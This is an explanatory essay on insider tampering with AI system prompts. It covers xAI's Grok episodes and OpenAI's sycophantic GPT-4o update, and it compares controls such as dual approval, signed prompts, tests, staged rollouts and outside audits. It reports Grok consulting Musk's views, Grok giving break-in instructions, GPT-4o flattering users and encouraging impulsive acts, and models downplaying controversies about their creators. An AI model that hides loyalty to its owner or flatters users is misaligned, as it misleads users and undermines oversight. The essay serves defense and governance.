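Some of this research uses Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions as an example. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, the conference paper behind the LessWrong summary, describes a deployed model that would "systematically consult a specific individual's views" before answering some sensitive questions. "Systematically" is too strong for what outsiders saw. Grok searched for Musk's views on some political questions and not on others, and xAI's explanation, which Willison quoted, covered only questions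 that asked for Grok's own opinion. If xAI was right that nobody intended the behavior, it also doesn't meet the paper's definition of a secret loyalty. Nor was it well hidden, since users could read the searches on their screens. Still, it shows that a model can defer to its owner without a known instruction to do so.

#### Were these just product errors?

These episodes arguably have little to do with coups. Nobody gained power from Grok's replies about South Africa. xAI's staff made mistakes in a consumer product, users complained, and the company reversed the changes within hours or a day.

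Companies also edit system prompts as ordinary maintenance, and a company that does so often will sometimes make a mistake. Drew Breunig examined the 17,000-word system prompt of Anthropic's Claude and found many passages that Anthropic seemed to have added to fix problems after release, Platformer reported. One stated that Trump was president, because Claude's training data ended before he took office.

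Crude meddling may make people harder to manipulate. Platformer quoted the writer Max Read, who thought Musk's attempts to control Grok would lead people to see AI as something its owners can steer, and so to be as suspicious of a chatbot as of "any newspaper or cable channel".

These points are mostly right about the harm, but reversing an edit doesn't undo what people have already read. Stancil still had to deal with the instructions for breaking into his home after xAI had turned the update off. The argument about insiders also depends on how easy such a change is. The person who inserted a clumsy sentence in May could have inserted a careful one with the same access and about the same effort. The consequences depend on where the model is used, and the US military now uses Grok too. The episodes are therefore weak evidence that anyone at xAI is planning something sinister, but much better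 evidence that xAI's controls would not have stopped such a person.

### Which controls would have stopped which episode?

The table assumes that xAI's accounts of the three changes are accurate.

| Control | February prompt edit | May prompt edit | July code update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory second approval | Probably | Yes, if nobody could bypass it | Only if the reviewer noticed the old instructions |
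| Signed deployments | Yes, if one person could not sign alone | Yes, if one person could not sign alone | No |
| Behavioral tests before release | Only with a question about misinformation | Yes | Only with hostile threads |
| Staged rollout | Unlikely | Would have limited the damage | Would have limited the damage |
| Automatic publication | No, but users could already read the prompt | No, but it would have exposed the text | Only if it included upstream code's instructions |
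| Outside check of the running prompt | No, but it would have revealed the edit | No, but it would have revealed the edit | Only if it included upstream code's instructions |

Requiring a second person's approval would probably have worked in February because, by Babuschkin's account, the employee had asked nobody. A colleague might have approved the sentence, but would at least have had a chance to notice that it named the company's owner. In May someone got around an existing review process, so another written rule would not have helped. The software that deploys prompts has to block any text that a second person hasn't approved.

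Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve any new model before it goes live, with a log of who approved it, which tests they ran and how the model should behave. With such a log in July, a reviewer who missed the revived instructions could still have asked for proof that the bot behaved as the log specified.

They also warn that many security measures reduce productivity, which discourages companies from adopting them. Changing the prompt is often the quickest way to fix a misbehaving model, so a company could let one engineer restore an approved prompt alone but require two people for new text.

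#### Signatures

A signed deployment makes approval harder to fake. After two people approve a prompt, the release system computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text that changes if anyone alters even one character, and signs it with a secret key. The servers recompute the hash and load the prompt only if the signature matches.

Banerjee and Aarne describe a check for model weights in which a company periodically compares the hash of the model it is running with the hash of the approved one. To check a prompt the same way, staff would have to sign the template, the upstream code and any instructions that code can add, since a valid signature on the template doesn't cover text that other software adds to the prompt.

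Signatures would not have stopped the July update if engineers had released it in the normal way, because a signature proves only that the running version is the approved one, and a bad version can be approved.

#### Tests and staged rollouts

Almost any test would have caught the May edit. If half of all replies were affected, five random questions would have had a 97% chance of producing at least one affected reply, and an automated test can run hundreds of questions in minutes.

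Catching the problem with the July update would have required a more specific test. In a statement quoted by Engadget, xAI said the old instructions made Grok copy the tone of earlier posts in a thread, so Grok might have answered normally when questioned outside a thread or in a polite one. Testers would have had to run hostile threads through the complete bot, including its upstream code. To catch the February change, they would have had to ask Grok who spreads misinformation on X and notice which sources were missing.

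In a staged rollout, a company first releases a change to a small share of users and watches what happens. If xAI had applied the May edit to only 1% of requests, there would have been a handful of replies instead of the "dozens if not hundreds" that Ars Technica found.

A staged rollout also makes faults harder for outsiders to detect. If a fault affects 1% of the new version's replies and the company gives that version to 1% of users, only 0.01% of all replies are bad, and an outsider needs about 30,000 random samples instead of 299. The company's staff can sample only the new version's replies, so they have to monitor the rollout.

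#### Publication and outside verification

Automatically publishing Grok's system prompt, as Willison proposed in July, might have deterred the person who made the May edit, though it would not have blocked the edit. It would also have let readers check whether the prompt Grok recited was real.

Outside verification could detect whether the company publishes one prompt and runs another. An auditor could keep a hash of the approved instructions and ask for the hash of the running ones at unannounced times. The second hash would have to come from a source that xAI's staff can't easily falsify. For weights, Banerjee and Aarne suggest a channel enforced by hardware, and the same idea could work for a prompt's fixed text. The hash would exclude users' questions, so the auditor would not need to read anyone's conversations.

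### The OpenAI update that passed review

On April 24 and 25, 2025, less than three weeks before the South Africa replies, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's model became more sycophantic without anyone bypassing the company's procedures. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI had combined several training changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check, and that users' ratings can favor agreeable answers.

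The update then went through four kinds of checks. The automated tests of its behavior generally looked good, and the company ran its usual safety tests. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it. Some of the experts who tried it by hand said its behavior "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy, so the company had to weigh good test results against a few people's unease. It released the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

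OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday and saw by Sunday that something was wrong, although many users enjoyed the faulty behavior. Late that day it edited the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. So this update stayed live longer than either the May edit or the July update at xAI, even though it had been reviewed and authorized.

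Proper review might not have fixed Grok. OpenAI had several of the controls in the table, including tests before release and a trial on a small group. The trial may have made matters worse, because OpenAI measured approval and flattery wins approval. A second approver at xAI could likewise have passed a bad prompt if the available tests showed no problem.

OpenAI's review left records that helped the company explain the failure. It could describe the tests it had run, the warning it had overruled and the test it lacked, although outsiders have only its own account. In its July apology, xAI identified three lines of text but did not say whether anyone had tested the update or doubted it before release. OpenAI also promised to treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a release, and to announce even subtle updates. If it follows the first of these rules,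 a tester who thinks a model feels off will have a much better chance of stopping its release.

### What could bind an owner?

Every control inside xAI depends on people who work for Musk. He can replace a reviewer, tell two engineers to approve a prompt, or decide that a slanted answer passes the test. xAI deliberately restored the line permitting "politically incorrect" claims a week after the Nazi posts, and if a second approval had been mandatory, the second reviewer would presumably have given it.

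Banerjee and Aarne single out executives for this reason. Senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence internal reviews. They also worry about junior engineers, who work directly on the models and attract less attention. But it's not clear who at xAI could discipline Musk the way a company can discipline an engineer.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends "zero-trust governance" for access to a company's training systems, "including for executives". Under zero trust, the system checks every access request, regardless of the person's rank or whether they are already inside the network. If xAI applied this to prompts, Musk could not quietly edit one alone. He could still order the edit, but at least two other people would know about it and be named in the log, so he would again need other people's cooperation to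 make a secret change.

Those people must be able to refuse or report the order. With whistleblower protection, staff can report an order given by phone, which an auditor could not find in the files. xAI promises to protect staff who report violations of its risk framework, but that promise might not cover an engineer who reports a secret political instruction, because the framework has no rule about who may edit a prompt. The lawsuit by Devin Kim, who says xAI fired him over a safety presentation, is unlikely to encourage staff to test the promise.

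An outside auditor is more independent than an employee, as long as the owner cannot dismiss the auditor or block a report. The auditor would need to see the change log, the approvals and the running prompt, because questioning the chatbot would miss most subtle edits. A company is unlikely to offer all of this access, so a regulator or a large customer would probably have to demand it.

Published rules of behavior give both groups a standard to check a model against. OpenAI's public Model Spec discourages sycophancy, so anyone could see that the April update broke the company's own rules. xAI could publish a rule that Grok must treat Musk like any other public figure. Testers could then ask the same question about Musk and about other executives and compare the answers. Other companies' models might also fail such a test, since *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems play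 down controversies about their own creators.

Musk could rewrite a published rule, but he would have to do it in public. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* suggests that public scrutiny, market pressure and regulation may be able to deal with a loyalty that a company admits to.

Customers can also protect themselves without the owner's cooperation. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers and have employees use one to check another's output. An official who asks Grok for a summary of a dispute in South Africa could put the same question to a rival's model, which Musk cannot edit.
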